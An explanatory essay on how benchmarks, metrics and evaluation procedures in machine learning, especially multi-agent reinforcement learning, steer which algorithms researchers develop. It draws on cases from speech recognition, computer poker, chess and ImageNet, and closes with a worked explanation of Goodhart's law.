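# How Evaluation Metrics and Benchmarks Shape Which Algorithms Research Produces

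## How a multi-agent learning algorithm is tested

Machine learning researchers usually judge a new algorithm by comparing its scores on a set of test problems with those of older algorithms. They tend to publish and build on the algorithms that score well, so the choice of test problems and scoring rules can influence which algorithms researchers develop as well as how those algorithms rank.

Multi-agent learning is the study of algorithms that learn while other agents, often also learning, act in the same environment. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) lists warehouse robots, board games, self-driving cars and automated trading among the field's applications. In all of these, an agent's success depends partly on what the others do. People can also reasonably disagree about what counts as success, since a driver who always gets home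 first may leave other drivers worse off.

### Algorithm, policy and agent

Much of the field uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Researchers design and want to compare learning algorithms, the procedures that turn this experience into behaviour. One training run of an algorithm produces a policy, which *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines as a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state of the environment. An agent is a player that follows some policy in an actual game. A policy can also take account of earlier moves, so an agent may adapt to its opponent during a match without further training.

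To test a multi-agent learning algorithm, researchers use it to train policies, let the resulting agents play games, and draw a conclusion about the algorithm from the agents' scores. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) note in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* that evaluators across AI typically assess an algorithm through its effect on the systems that employ it. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, compared algorithms on 21 multi-player games. In each game they trained a group of policies, one per player, for a billion steps, and then drew players at random from the group for the tests. They trained each algorithm only once per game. A second run with different random numbers can produce a noticeably better or worse group, so an algorithm's score partly reflects the luck of its single run, and the conclusion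 drawn from it can be wrong.

### Five choices behind a score

A benchmark is a shared set of test cases with fixed metrics and a fixed testing procedure. According to Burden and colleagues, the rationale is that under constant conditions, any difference in results must come from the systems being tested.

The designer of a benchmark or one-off evaluation makes five choices. The first two are the games and the other players in each game; a game together with its other players is one test case. The third is a metric, which turns what happened in a test case into a number. The fourth is an aggregation rule, which combines many such numbers into one ranking. The fifth is a procedure, which sets how much training each algorithm gets, how many times to repeat the training, and which games or players to hold out of training and tuning until the final test.

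Multi-agent learning algorithms can be tested in very different ways. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, had learning agents play against programs from past competitions. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, tested algorithms on games small enough for a computer to work out the perfect counter-strategy.

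| Choice | Lanctot and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Rock-paper-scissors, 1,000 rounds per match | 18 small games, including versions of poker and liar's dice |
| Other players | 43 programs from competitions of the early 2000s | A perfect adversary |
| Metric | Average winnings; largest average loss to any one program | What a perfect adversary could gain |
| Aggregation rule | Winnings minus largest loss | Average over the training games, to select an algorithm |
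| Procedure | Five training runs for most learning agents | Tuning on four games, with fourteen held out |

Of the five, procedure seems the most routine, but it causes a lot of trouble. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reviewed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which agents share a common goal. A third of the papers gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Reported results for the same algorithm on the same task varied widely, and some of the variation remained after the reviewers matched the software version, the training time and every other detail the papers mentioned. They recommend ten independent training runs as a default, with 32 test episodes (complete plays of the game) after every 10,000 steps of training.

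*Comparative Study of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Algorithms in Parameterized Action Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, reports averages over ten runs, with identical settings for every algorithm. This can make the comparison unfair, because a setting that suits one algorithm may make another perform badly. Gorsane and colleagues instead ask researchers to tune every competing algorithm with the same computing budget.

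The choice of test maps can change which algorithm comes out ahead. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a popular benchmark in which a team of separately controlled units fights battles on maps from a video game. Its creators published raw data in which an algorithm named QMIX outperformed one named VDN across 14 maps. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed those data and confirmed the lead. They then used the same training runs but kept only six of the maps, two easy, two medium and two hard, which is a common spread in published papers. QMIX's advantage in performance disappeared, and VDN now needed less experience to learn. They chose the six maps to demonstrate the problem, so the result doesn't show how often such reversals happen in practice. But the benchmark had no compulsory set of maps, and an author could have made the same selection after seeing the results.

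### Three kinds of game

Most of the terms for describing a good result come from game theory. Its simplest tool is the payoff matrix. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives the row player's reward, then the column player's. The three matrices below come from Albrecht and colleagues.

In a zero-sum game the rewards in every cell add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example:

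| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Paper** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Scissors** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player's best reply is the policy that earns the most against the other players' current policies. Game theory calls policies strategies, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which every player is playing a best reply to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. In the only Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose at random, with probability one third for each move. If one player favoured rock, the other could gain by playing paper more often.

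In a purely cooperative game all players receive the same reward. Here two players have to make the same choice:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

The game has three equilibria. Both players can choose A, both can choose B, or each can toss a coin to decide. If your partner tosses a coin, you will match half the time whatever you do, so you can't do better by changing your own strategy, and each of you earns 5 on average. This is still an equilibrium, even though each of you would earn 10 by matching every time. An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no alternative would make one player better off without making another worse off. Requiring an equilibrium to be Pareto-optimal rules out coin-tossing and leaves the two matching outcomes.

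A mixed-motive game is one in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Du and colleagues illustrate the idea with a football team. Players who care only about winning are in a cooperative game. Pay each of them a bonus per goal and the game becomes mixed-motive, because a player may now shoot when a pass would serve the team better. The most famous case is the Prisoner's Dilemma:

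| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −5 | −3, −3 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting gets you 0 instead of −1, and if the other player defects, it gets you −3 instead of −5. Defecting is always better, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, even though both players would get −1 instead of −3 if they cooperated. Mutual defection is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto-optimal. The two outcomes where only one player defects are Pareto-optimal because the defector gets the highest possible reward and would get less in any other outcome. Pareto-optimality therefore can't be used to rank −1 for each player against 0 for one and −5 for the other. Ranking them requires a welfare function, which rates an outcome for the group as a whole.

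Most test games are much larger than these and last hundreds of moves. The same ideas apply, but a player's expected total reward replaces the entry in a cell.

### Self-play and exploitability

In self-play, a policy trains against copies of itself or against other policies learning in the same run. This is convenient, and it gives the learner opponents that improve at about the same pace as it does. Researchers can then test the policies with those same partners, which gives a self-play score, or with partners from separate training runs, which gives a cross-play score.

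In a zero-sum game like rock-paper-scissors, a self-play score is nearly worthless. Two copies of the same player will break even on average however badly they play. Researchers therefore often measure exploitability: how much the players could gain, on average, by switching to their best replies. Li and colleagues define it, for N players following a set of policies π, as

Exploitability(π) = (1/N) × Σᵢ [ max over πᵢ′ of uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π) ]

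Here uᵢ(π) is player i's expected payoff under the current policies, π₋ᵢ denotes the other players' policies, and πᵢ′ is any policy player i could adopt instead. The bracketed term is player i's gain from switching to a best reply, and the formula averages that gain over all players.

If two players both always play rock, every round is a draw and each earns 0. The best reply to rock is paper, which earns 1, so each player could gain 1 − 0 = 1 by switching while the other keeps playing rock. Exploitability is the average of these gains, (1 + 1)/2 = 1 per round. At the Nash equilibrium, where both players choose each move with equal probability, neither can gain by switching and exploitability is 0.

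Lanctot and colleagues rate a single player with a one-sided version of this measure, the amount that a best-responding opponent would win from that player. A player who always plays rock loses 1 point per round to an opponent who always plays paper, or 1,000 points over a 1,000-round match, which is the largest possible loss.

*OpenSpiel* (2019), the paper behind a software library of games, explains that this metric is attractive because an equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees the best possible worst-case result, though not many wins. A player who chooses at random averages 0 against the 43 competition programs, while the strongest of them, Greenberg, averages 288 points per match.

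The choice of metric can change which program ranks higher. Two other programs in the same population, PhasenBott and Shofar, average 232 and 152 points per match, so PhasenBott is clearly better on average winnings. But PhasenBott loses 112 points per match to the program that exploits it best, while Shofar loses only 17. When Lanctot and colleagues subtract these losses from average winnings, Shofar scores 135 and PhasenBott 121. This calculation gives the two metrics equal weight. If exploitability counted for less than about 85 per cent as much as winnings, PhasenBott would rank above Shofar.

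Exploitability also gets harder to measure as games grow. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) describes the usual workaround, which is to freeze one agent's policy so that its opponent faces an ordinary single-agent task. A standard learning algorithm can then search for a good reply. If the search misses the best reply, the agent looks less exploitable than it is. In the rock-paper-scissors population, the most damaging of the 43 programs against each victim won an average of 316 points per match. Exploiters that Lanctot and colleagues trained specially for each victim won an average of 420.

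### Why the other players are part of the test

When a single learner is tested in a maze, the maze stays the same from one attempt to the next, and the score depends on the policy and the maze. When there are other players, the score also depends on them. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock wins 1,000 points from one who always chooses scissors, loses 1,000 to one who always chooses paper, and averages −610 against the 43 programs, so it would be odd to treat any one of these as the player's real score.

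The same dependence arises during training. Du and colleagues describe how each agent's learning changes the environment for the others, so what worked earlier may no longer work. The problem continues after training. Leibo and colleagues point out that a policy that is effective against one fixed set of co-players could become useless if those co-players change.

The scores of IMPALA, a reinforcement-learning algorithm originally designed for single agents, varied widely with the choice of opponents. When Lanctot and colleagues trained two IMPALA agents against each other, the best result against the 43 programs was an average of 16 points per match. When they trained IMPALA against the 43 programs, the average reached about 220. They then trained it against 33 of the programs and tested it on the other ten, repeating this with 50 different selections of ten, and the average fell to between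 120 and 130. Some training settings differed between these experiments, but the learning algorithm was the same. A benchmark designer would therefore have to choose IMPALA's training and test opponents before reporting how good it is at rock-paper-scissors.

Outside the laboratory, the designer may not know what mix of other agents the algorithm will meet. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. Its cars may be a small minority among human drivers and other companies' cars, or they may become most of the traffic, and the proportion could change from one day to the next if a competitor recalled its vehicles. A trial with a few of the company's cars among human drivers doesn't show how they would behave if they filled the road.

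## The argument that evaluation decides which methods get built

The choice of opponents made a large difference to IMPALA's scores, and a choice like that can also affect whether researchers keep working on an algorithm. A researcher may drop IMPALA after seeing a low score but spend a year improving it after seeing a high one. Bernard Koch, who studies how scientific fields change, considers evaluation "fundamentally prospective", according to the University of Chicago's *Cultural Evolution and Deep Learning*. What a field publishes and promotes affects what it works on next, even though evaluation seems to come at the end of a project.

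The full argument has four steps:

1. Designers try many variants of an algorithm and keep the ones with the best measured scores.
2. Reviewers, funders and users favour algorithms with high scores, so those algorithms attract more work.
3. Rival designs rank differently under different evaluations.
4. A different evaluation would therefore have left researchers with different algorithms.

Any of the first three steps could be false. Designers might choose mainly on theory or taste and run benchmarks only to report results. Grants and publications might go to low-scoring ideas about as often as to high-scoring ones. Or every sensible evaluation might rank rival designs in the same order, so the choice of evaluation wouldn't matter. Even if all three steps are right, the conclusion could be false, because something else, such as cheaper computing, might have led researchers to the same algorithms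 whatever they measured. A more modest version of the argument treats evaluation as one of several influences on what researchers build, and most of the historical evidence bears on that version.

### The Common Task Framework

The modern benchmark grew out of a funding problem. From the 1960s into the 1980s, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the main American sponsor of AI research, gave large grants to a few laboratories but had no good way to judge what they produced. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) quotes a history of one DARPA initiative that describes managers gauging progress from a speaker's "body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

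Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, proposed a contest. Teams would write programs to transcribe a recording they had never encountered, the program that got the most words right would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. This became the Common Task Framework. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) lists its parts as public training data, a set of competitors with the same task, and a referee who scores their entries.

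The first contest, in 1987, had two entries. A team at Carnegie Mellon University entered a program built on hand-written rules, and BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that learns from recordings which sounds tend to follow which. The statistical model, a kind linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", won narrowly. DARPA invited five more teams the next year, and the statistical model beat the rule-based program decisively.

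Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, but the contest gave researchers a reason to work on a method that many of them had looked down on. Counting correct words ignores what the words mean and how much each one matters to the sentence, so a different metric might have led researchers to a different method. But nobody reran the contest with a metric that accounted for meaning and importance, and the rule-based program might have lost anyway. By the late 1980s, computers had also become fast enough, and recordings plentiful enough, to train statistical models properly.

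Automatic scoring made research much faster. Raji and colleagues report that researchers could evaluate an experiment every hour, whereas results had previously come about twice a year. This is a large benefit, but it also gives the score more influence over design. Researchers who get hourly results can try each design option and keep the one that scores best, instead of settling most design questions by judgement.

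Heuristics are methods that look for good solutions to hard problems without guaranteeing the best one. Researchers usually compared them by racing them, and J. N. Hooker, who worked on optimisation, thought they learned too little this way. In *Testing Heuristics* (1995), Hooker objected that a race shows which algorithm is faster but not why. Racing also requires polished code, which takes time away from experiments, and Hooker thought the field had confused research with development. If one program beats another by 10 per cent, it may contain a better idea, or its author may have spent an extra month on the code. Researchers who build on the winner may therefore be keeping the worse idea. Hooker wanted controlled experiments like those in other empirical sciences. Seventeen years later, in *Fair Comparison of Population-based Heuristic Approaches*, Csébfalvi and Csébfalvi judged that the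 problem of fair comparison had "remained essentially the same".

Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, similarly complains that machine learning reviewers judge a contribution mainly by its effect on one number. As a remedy, Diaz-Rodriguez proposes testing the predictions that follow from an idea. For instance, the technique mixup trains a network on blends of two examples. The idea is that the network's outputs will then change smoothly from one example to the other. A researcher can check this by measuring the outputs along the way, even if the accuracy score hardly moves.

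### Who rewards high scores

There is good evidence that designers choose methods by their benchmark scores. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) note that researchers adopted dropout and batch normalization, two important techniques for training neural networks, because they improved results on ImageNet, a benchmark in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Freiesleben and Zezulka also borrow the phrase "iron rule" for the expectation that a new algorithm should beat the best existing score.

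According to Koch and Peterson, reviewers at the main machine learning venues gradually came to require a record benchmark result instead of theoretical novelty, although such a result wasn't always enough for acceptance. The safest career choice was then to make small changes to the current best method. This favours whichever method is already ahead, so a new approach may need to beat a rival that has had years of small improvements.

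Funders sometimes set up benchmarks to steer research. Raji and colleagues report that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology spent more than $6.5 million on a face recognition challenge between 1993 and 1998 because the Department of Defense wanted more research on the technology. Netflix ran a prize competition from 2006 to 2009 to get better film recommendations. Both sponsors assumed that researchers would work on whatever the contest measured.

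Researchers' own accounts are more mixed. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists about leaderboards, the public tables that rank large language models. They recruited five PhD students, one master's student and two postdoctoral researchers through the University of Waterloo and personal referrals. Three worked on natural language processing, two on human-computer interaction, two on systems and privacy, and one in another area.

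All three language researchers said that reviewers expected comparisons with the best current models. The researchers in human-computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported no such pressure. One participant said reviewers had asked why a project hadn't used a larger model, which the participant couldn't afford to run. The pressure on authors therefore seems to depend on the field, but the groups, of two or three people each, are too small to establish this. Sadeghi and colleagues don't claim that their findings generalise.

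When choosing a model for their own work, seven of the eight relied mainly on recommendations from peers, though those peers may have consulted a leaderboard first. Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that all eight distrusted leaderboards yet still used them as a rough guide, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand. One language researcher used leaderboards to find areas where the top models did badly and worked on those, the opposite of what the argument predicts.

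These interviews are about choosing among finished models, so they provide little evidence of how designers pick between variants of an algorithm. They are still evidence against the idea that everyone adopts whatever ranks first.

### Two ways to win at poker

The Annual Computer Poker Competition ranked programs by two rules, so its results are useful for checking whether rankings change with the evaluation. IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*, written by a member of a competing team, describes both. "Total bankroll" adds up a program's winnings against every opponent. "Instant run-off" eliminates the program with the lowest winnings, recalculates the totals without it, and repeats until one is left. The rules have varied a little. The *2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary* reports that the run-off that year counted wins and losses instead of chips.

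An invented example with three programs shows how the rules can disagree. Each row gives a program's winnings against the others.

| Program | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | −10 | +100 | +90 |
| B | +10 | – | +20 | +30 |
| C | −100 | −20 | – | −120 |

A has the highest total because it takes a lot of money from C, the weakest player. In the run-off, C goes out first, so only the match between A and B counts, and B wins it. A designer should therefore work on exploiting weak opponents to win on total bankroll, but on holding up against strong ones to win the run-off.

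In 2010 the two rules produced different winners in two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The Computer Poker Research Group (2010), a team at the University of Alberta, lists PULPO as the winner on total bankroll and Rockhopper as the winner of the instant run-off. No entry finished in the top three under both rules. Alberta placed two entries, Hyperborean-TBR under total bankroll and Hyperborean-IRO under instant run-off, each named with its rule's initials. The total bankroll winner in the no-limit game, from Carnegie Mellon, also had "TBR" in its name.

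So at least some teams prepared entries for a particular rule. This is direct evidence that an evaluation affects what people build, though on a small scale. But an entry is a finished program, and Alberta could have produced both of its entries by running the same algorithm with different settings.

The 2016 competition shows how easily luck can make the two rules disagree. In February, Carnegie Mellon University announced that its program Baby Tartanian8 had come first on total bankroll and third in the run-off of the no-limit game. In August, Waugh (2016), in *ACPC 2016*, told competitors that the run-off result was invalid. The organisers had played extra matches to separate the top four programs, but a software error had dealt the same sequence of cards in all of them, so there were in effect only two independent matches between the top programs. Spice and Froelich, in *Carnegie Mellon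 “Baby Tartanian8” Pokerbot Sweeps Annual Competition*, reported that after the correction Baby Tartanian8 had won under both rules.

Poker provides better evidence that teams build for the scoring rule than that the rule changes which program is best. In the 2014 no-limit game, the Computer Poker Research Group names Prelude, Hyperborean and Slumbot as the leading programs in the run-off and Nyx, Prelude and Slumbot on total bankroll, but the differences within each group were too small to be statistically significant. In 2017 the organisers were only about 65 per cent confident in the order of the top two on total bankroll, according to *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available*. Luck may also have contributed to the 2010 split.

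### Rankings that stay the same

ImageNet is the best-documented case against the claim that rankings depend on the evaluation. Freiesleben and Zezulka use it to work out what a benchmark score can validly show. They compare a benchmark to a psychological test, where a score supports a conclusion only with the help of further assumptions, and write this as

M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for the assumptions, and I for the inference someone wants to draw. More ambitious inferences need more assumptions. Four of the inferences they discuss matter here.

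| Inference from a score | Assumptions it needs |
|---|---|
| The model will do as well on new data of the same kind | The test data are independent of the model, randomly sampled and numerous enough |
| It will do as well on other benchmarks for the task | Performance holds up across related problems and data, and one metric is informative about others |
| It is good at the task itself | The problem, the data and the metric represent the task |
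| People should use it for a given purpose | The decision rule reflects usefulness, is fair across groups and has no harmful effects on the wider system |

Freiesleben and Zezulka find that ImageNet scores fail as absolute measurements. When Recht and colleagues used the original method to collect new photographs in 2019, models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse on them, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 ImageNet models on other image classification problems and found nearly the same ranking.

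Salaudeen and Hardt (2026) come closest to testing the whole argument. They trained six well-known algorithms, each of which had improved on earlier ImageNet results, on ImageNot, a deliberately different set of images. The algorithms produced similar gains there, so the field would probably have made the same choices among those six if it had used ImageNot from the start.

That result is less damaging to the argument than it first appears, because all six algorithms became well known by doing well on ImageNet. The comparison left out designs that researchers abandoned after a poor ImageNet score, which a different benchmark might have saved. The alternative benchmarks also tested much the same ability, labeling pictures correctly, and didn't measure how much data or electricity an algorithm needed or whether anyone could explain its answers. Even a fairly small change of metric, in which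 experts allowed several correct labels per image, shrank the gains from one model to the next.

In multi-agent learning, there is less reason to expect methods to rank in the same order on every test, and QMIX no longer led VDN in StarCraft when the maps changed. ImageNet shows that such changes in ranking are not inevitable, since a field could replace every image in its benchmark and still find that the same methods rank highest.

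### Chess and deep search

The best-known historical case is chess. AI researchers called it the fruit fly of their field, meaning a simple system they could study to learn about more complicated ones. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, argues that they learned less from it than they hoped, because chess tournaments rewarded one technique so strongly that researchers neglected others.

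The technique is called minimax. The program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on to some depth. It scores each final position, for example by counting the pieces left on the board, and works backwards, assuming that each player will choose their best move. Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black can reach positions worth +3 or −2 to White, and after the second, positions worth +1 or 0. Black would choose −2 in the first case and 0 in the second, so White should play the second move, even though the first offers a chance of +3.

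A typical chess position has about 38 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead, two by each player, means considering about two million positions. In 1950, Claude Shannon wrote the first article on programming a computer to play chess, and he described two ways to handle this. A "Type A" program would examine every move to a limited depth. A "Type B" program would use knowledge of chess to pick a few promising moves and ignore the rest, as human players do. Shannon preferred Type B but worked out only Type A in detail.

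Type A won. A refinement called alpha–beta pruning let it skip moves that couldn't affect the result. In the example, a program that has already found the move worth 0 can reject the other as soon as it finds Black's reply worth −2. Ensmenger writes that researchers almost completely abandoned Type B after a minimax program called Chess 4.0 won a championship in the early 1970s. Work on Type A led to IBM's Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions per second and beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

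For Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, the original goal of chess programs was to simulate human thought. Human players seldom look more than a move or two ahead, but a tournament measures only who wins, not how they choose their moves. John McCarthy, another founder, complained in 1997 that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race, in which case "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

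Ensmenger gives several other reasons for minimax's success. It was easy to program, and one version fit into 1,024 bytes of memory. It still worked when the code had mistakes, and hobbyists could improve one part without touching the rest. Above all, it got better whenever computers got faster. Some of these advantages would have helped it under almost any evaluation.

Ensmenger suggests that research might have gone in a different direction if researchers had used Go as their benchmark instead of chess. Go offers so many moves at each turn that minimax is of little use, and in 2011 the best Go programs still played like advanced amateurs. But this difficulty also makes Go a doubtful alternative for 1970. Ensmenger attributes much of chess's popularity to the steady, visible progress of chess programs. Researchers who had chosen Go might have had no progress to show and moved on to another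 game.

Changing the metric seems a more realistic alternative. Organisers could have kept chess but limited how many positions a program could examine, or scored programs on how well they predicted human moves. Either change would have removed much of the advantage of exhaustive search, though this is a guess because nobody held such a contest. Ensmenger's evidence is also a narrative history rather than a count of projects of each type.

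### Deep learning as a monoculture

Koch and Peterson make a similar claim about machine learning as a whole. They call the field an "epistemic monoculture", meaning a research community with a few dominant organisations, one main line of research and one standard of success. The line of research is deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, and the standard is accuracy on benchmarks.

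Koch and Peterson draw on 45 interviews, archival documents and about 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018. They searched the papers for keywords from five approaches and estimated how fast researchers were publishing on each. Work on neural networks began to grow rapidly in 2013, and they write that the other approaches "effectively faded away after 2013". By this they mean that the other approaches became a small share of the field, because researchers kept publishing about as much on them as before while the field grew quickly.

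The turning point was the 2012 ImageNet contest, which a neural network called AlexNet won by more than ten percentage points. Its design was nearly identical to that of a network from 1989, but AlexNet's creators trained it on graphics cards, which let them use 60 million adjustable parameters instead of 10,000.

AlexNet is strong evidence that hardware was the cause. Accuracy had been the main measure since the late 1980s, and for about 25 years decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks had coexisted under it, so benchmarking alone can't explain why neural networks took over. Koch and Peterson accept this, and also cite large datasets and investment by companies such as Google and Facebook as causes. They add that before 2012 reviewers and theorists considered more than accuracy. Papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the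 number of training examples, so methods that could learn from little data got credit for it. Tables of accuracy alone have since largely replaced these graphs.

Changing the metric affects how much a hardware advantage helps a method. A method that uses a thousand times more computing for a slightly better result ranks first on a benchmark that reports only accuracy, but may rank last on one that reports accuracy for a fixed amount of data or electricity. Faster chips would still have helped neural networks on the second kind of benchmark, but probably by less.

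Theory can also steer research, and not always for the better. In a 2017 award speech, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy because its practitioners couldn't explain why their methods worked. Yann LeCun, one of the field's pioneers, replied that refusing to use a method because you can't yet explain it is like looking for your keys under the street light when you dropped them somewhere else. If the field had required proofs, it might have developed a wider range of methods, but it might also have rejected deep learning, which worked.

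Another problem is reverse causation, since successful methods influence which benchmarks people make. The creators of GLUE, a popular set of language tests, asked colleagues for task ideas and received 30. Raji and colleagues report that one reason for rejecting a task was "insufficient headroom", meaning that existing programs already did too well on it. The creators of ImageNet added 90 breeds of dog to make the contest harder. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of Koch and Peterson's study, calls the relationship a "symbiosis". Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large neural networks excelled, and the networks were so hard to understand that researchers had few other ways to judge them.

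Money and publicity also play a part. In *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), an AIhub interview about an earlier study of datasets, Koch said that about a dozen institutions had created the datasets that account for half or more of all dataset use. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that the benchmarks AI developers highlight are less standard measurements than flexible stories for positioning a product in the market. If a developer can pick the benchmark after building the model, a high score is weak evidence of what influenced the design.

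Benchmarks can steer research even if research also shapes benchmarks, and each influence can reinforce the other. But this reverse causation makes the size of the benchmarks' effect very hard to estimate. Benchmarks, graphics cards, large datasets and corporate money all became more important over the same years, and there is no second machine learning field to compare against that lacked one of them.

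The most common defence of benchmarks is that they worked. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* accepts many of the criticisms but says that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did", and presents deep learning as their great triumph. Koch and Peterson likewise credit them with settling disputes that decades of argument had not resolved. This is a good reason to keep using benchmarks, but it doesn't count against the claim that evaluation steers research. Anyone who credits benchmarks with deep learning already accepts that evaluation affects what researchers build, and disagrees only about whether the effect was good.

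A better test would give the same designers the same computers but two different evaluations, then compare what they built. No one can do that with the history of a whole field, but researchers can do it when the designer is a program that searches for new algorithms. They change the score and run the search again.

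## Goodhart's law: when the score replaces the goal

An evaluation can steer research without harming it. DARPA's speech contest counted correct words, which steered researchers usefully if DARPA wanted programs that transcribe speech. Steering distorts research when it pulls researchers away from the goal, which can happen only if some way of raising the score doesn't serve the goal equally well.

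Goodhart's law, which began as a joke about monetary policy, is that a measure tends to track its goal less well once people optimise for the measure.

### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

In the early 1970s, several central banks tried to manage their economies by setting targets for the amount of money in circulation, whose relationship with the rest of the economy had been fairly predictable. That relationship then broke down. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any regular pattern in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

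In an account reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart calls his law a "humorous, throwaway line". The oil shock and high inflation of 1973–74 could explain some of the breakdown, but Goodhart noticed that it seemed worst for the measures that central banks targeted. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* describes a supporting 1985 study by Andersen, which found that in each country examined, the measure of money that the authorities targeted had a different relationship with the economy from the measures they did not target.

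The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote about audits of British universities in *'Improving ratings'*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Taken literally, this is too strong, because ImageNet accuracy was a target for years and still ranked models in nearly the same order as accuracy on new photographs did.

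The social scientist Donald Campbell made a related claim, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) suggests may be older than Goodhart's. Campbell wrote that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". While Goodhart and Strathern described damage to the measure, Campbell's claim also covers damage to the activity being measured. In a research field, this would mean worse algorithms as well as less informative scores.

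### The best of 100 algorithms

A small calculation shows how a gap can open even when nobody cheats and the score is right on average. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model is

M = G + error

where G is an algorithm's true value for the goal and M is its measured score. Suppose that true value and error are independent, and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A researcher tests 100 algorithms and keeps the one with the highest score.

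If the researcher could observe true value directly, the best of the 100 would have an expected value of about 2.5. Scores are more spread out than true values, because the variances of value and error add up to 1 + 1 = 2, which gives a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The winner's expected score is therefore about 2.5 × 1.41, or 3.5. Value and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average half of a high score is value and half is luck:

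E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)) = m/2

The winner's expected true value is about 1.8. The researcher overestimates it by about 1.8 and ends up with an algorithm about 0.7 worse than the best one available. Testing still helped, since an algorithm picked at random has an expected value of 0.

With 10,000 algorithms instead of 100, the winner's expected score rises to about 5.4 and its expected true value to about 2.7. More searching still finds better algorithms, but the winner's score rises more than its true value.

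Reducing the error is more efficient. If all of it comes from the luck of a single training run, averaging ten runs cuts its variance to a tenth, and the best of 100 then has an expected true value of about 2.4. Extra runs don't help with errors that recur every time, such as those caused by a set of maps that happens to suit one algorithm.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model and shows that the damage depends on how often very large errors occur. Goodhart's law is weak when errors are normally distributed, but it can be strong when they are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. If the errors have a heavier tail than the true values, higher scores among the top scorers tend to go with lower true values. A fairly high score may belong to a good algorithm with a modest error, but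 an extremely high one almost always comes from an extreme error.

Suppose one of the 100 algorithms happens to exploit a bug that adds 10 points to its score. It will almost certainly rank first, but its expected true value is 0, no better than a random pick.

### Four variants of the law

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimising a score can separate it from the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart. They note that these often occur together.

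The best-of-100 calculation is an example of regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score also selects for luck. Any benchmark that trains each algorithm only once is vulnerable to it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of intelligent agents, suggests that this variant is the easiest to overcome, because Bayes' rule gives the right amount by which to reduce each score. Here, that means halving every score, which corrects the overestimate but leaves the researcher with the same winner. The correction changes the ranking only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, a score of 3 from one training run becomes 1.5, while an average of 2 over ten runs becomes about 1.8.

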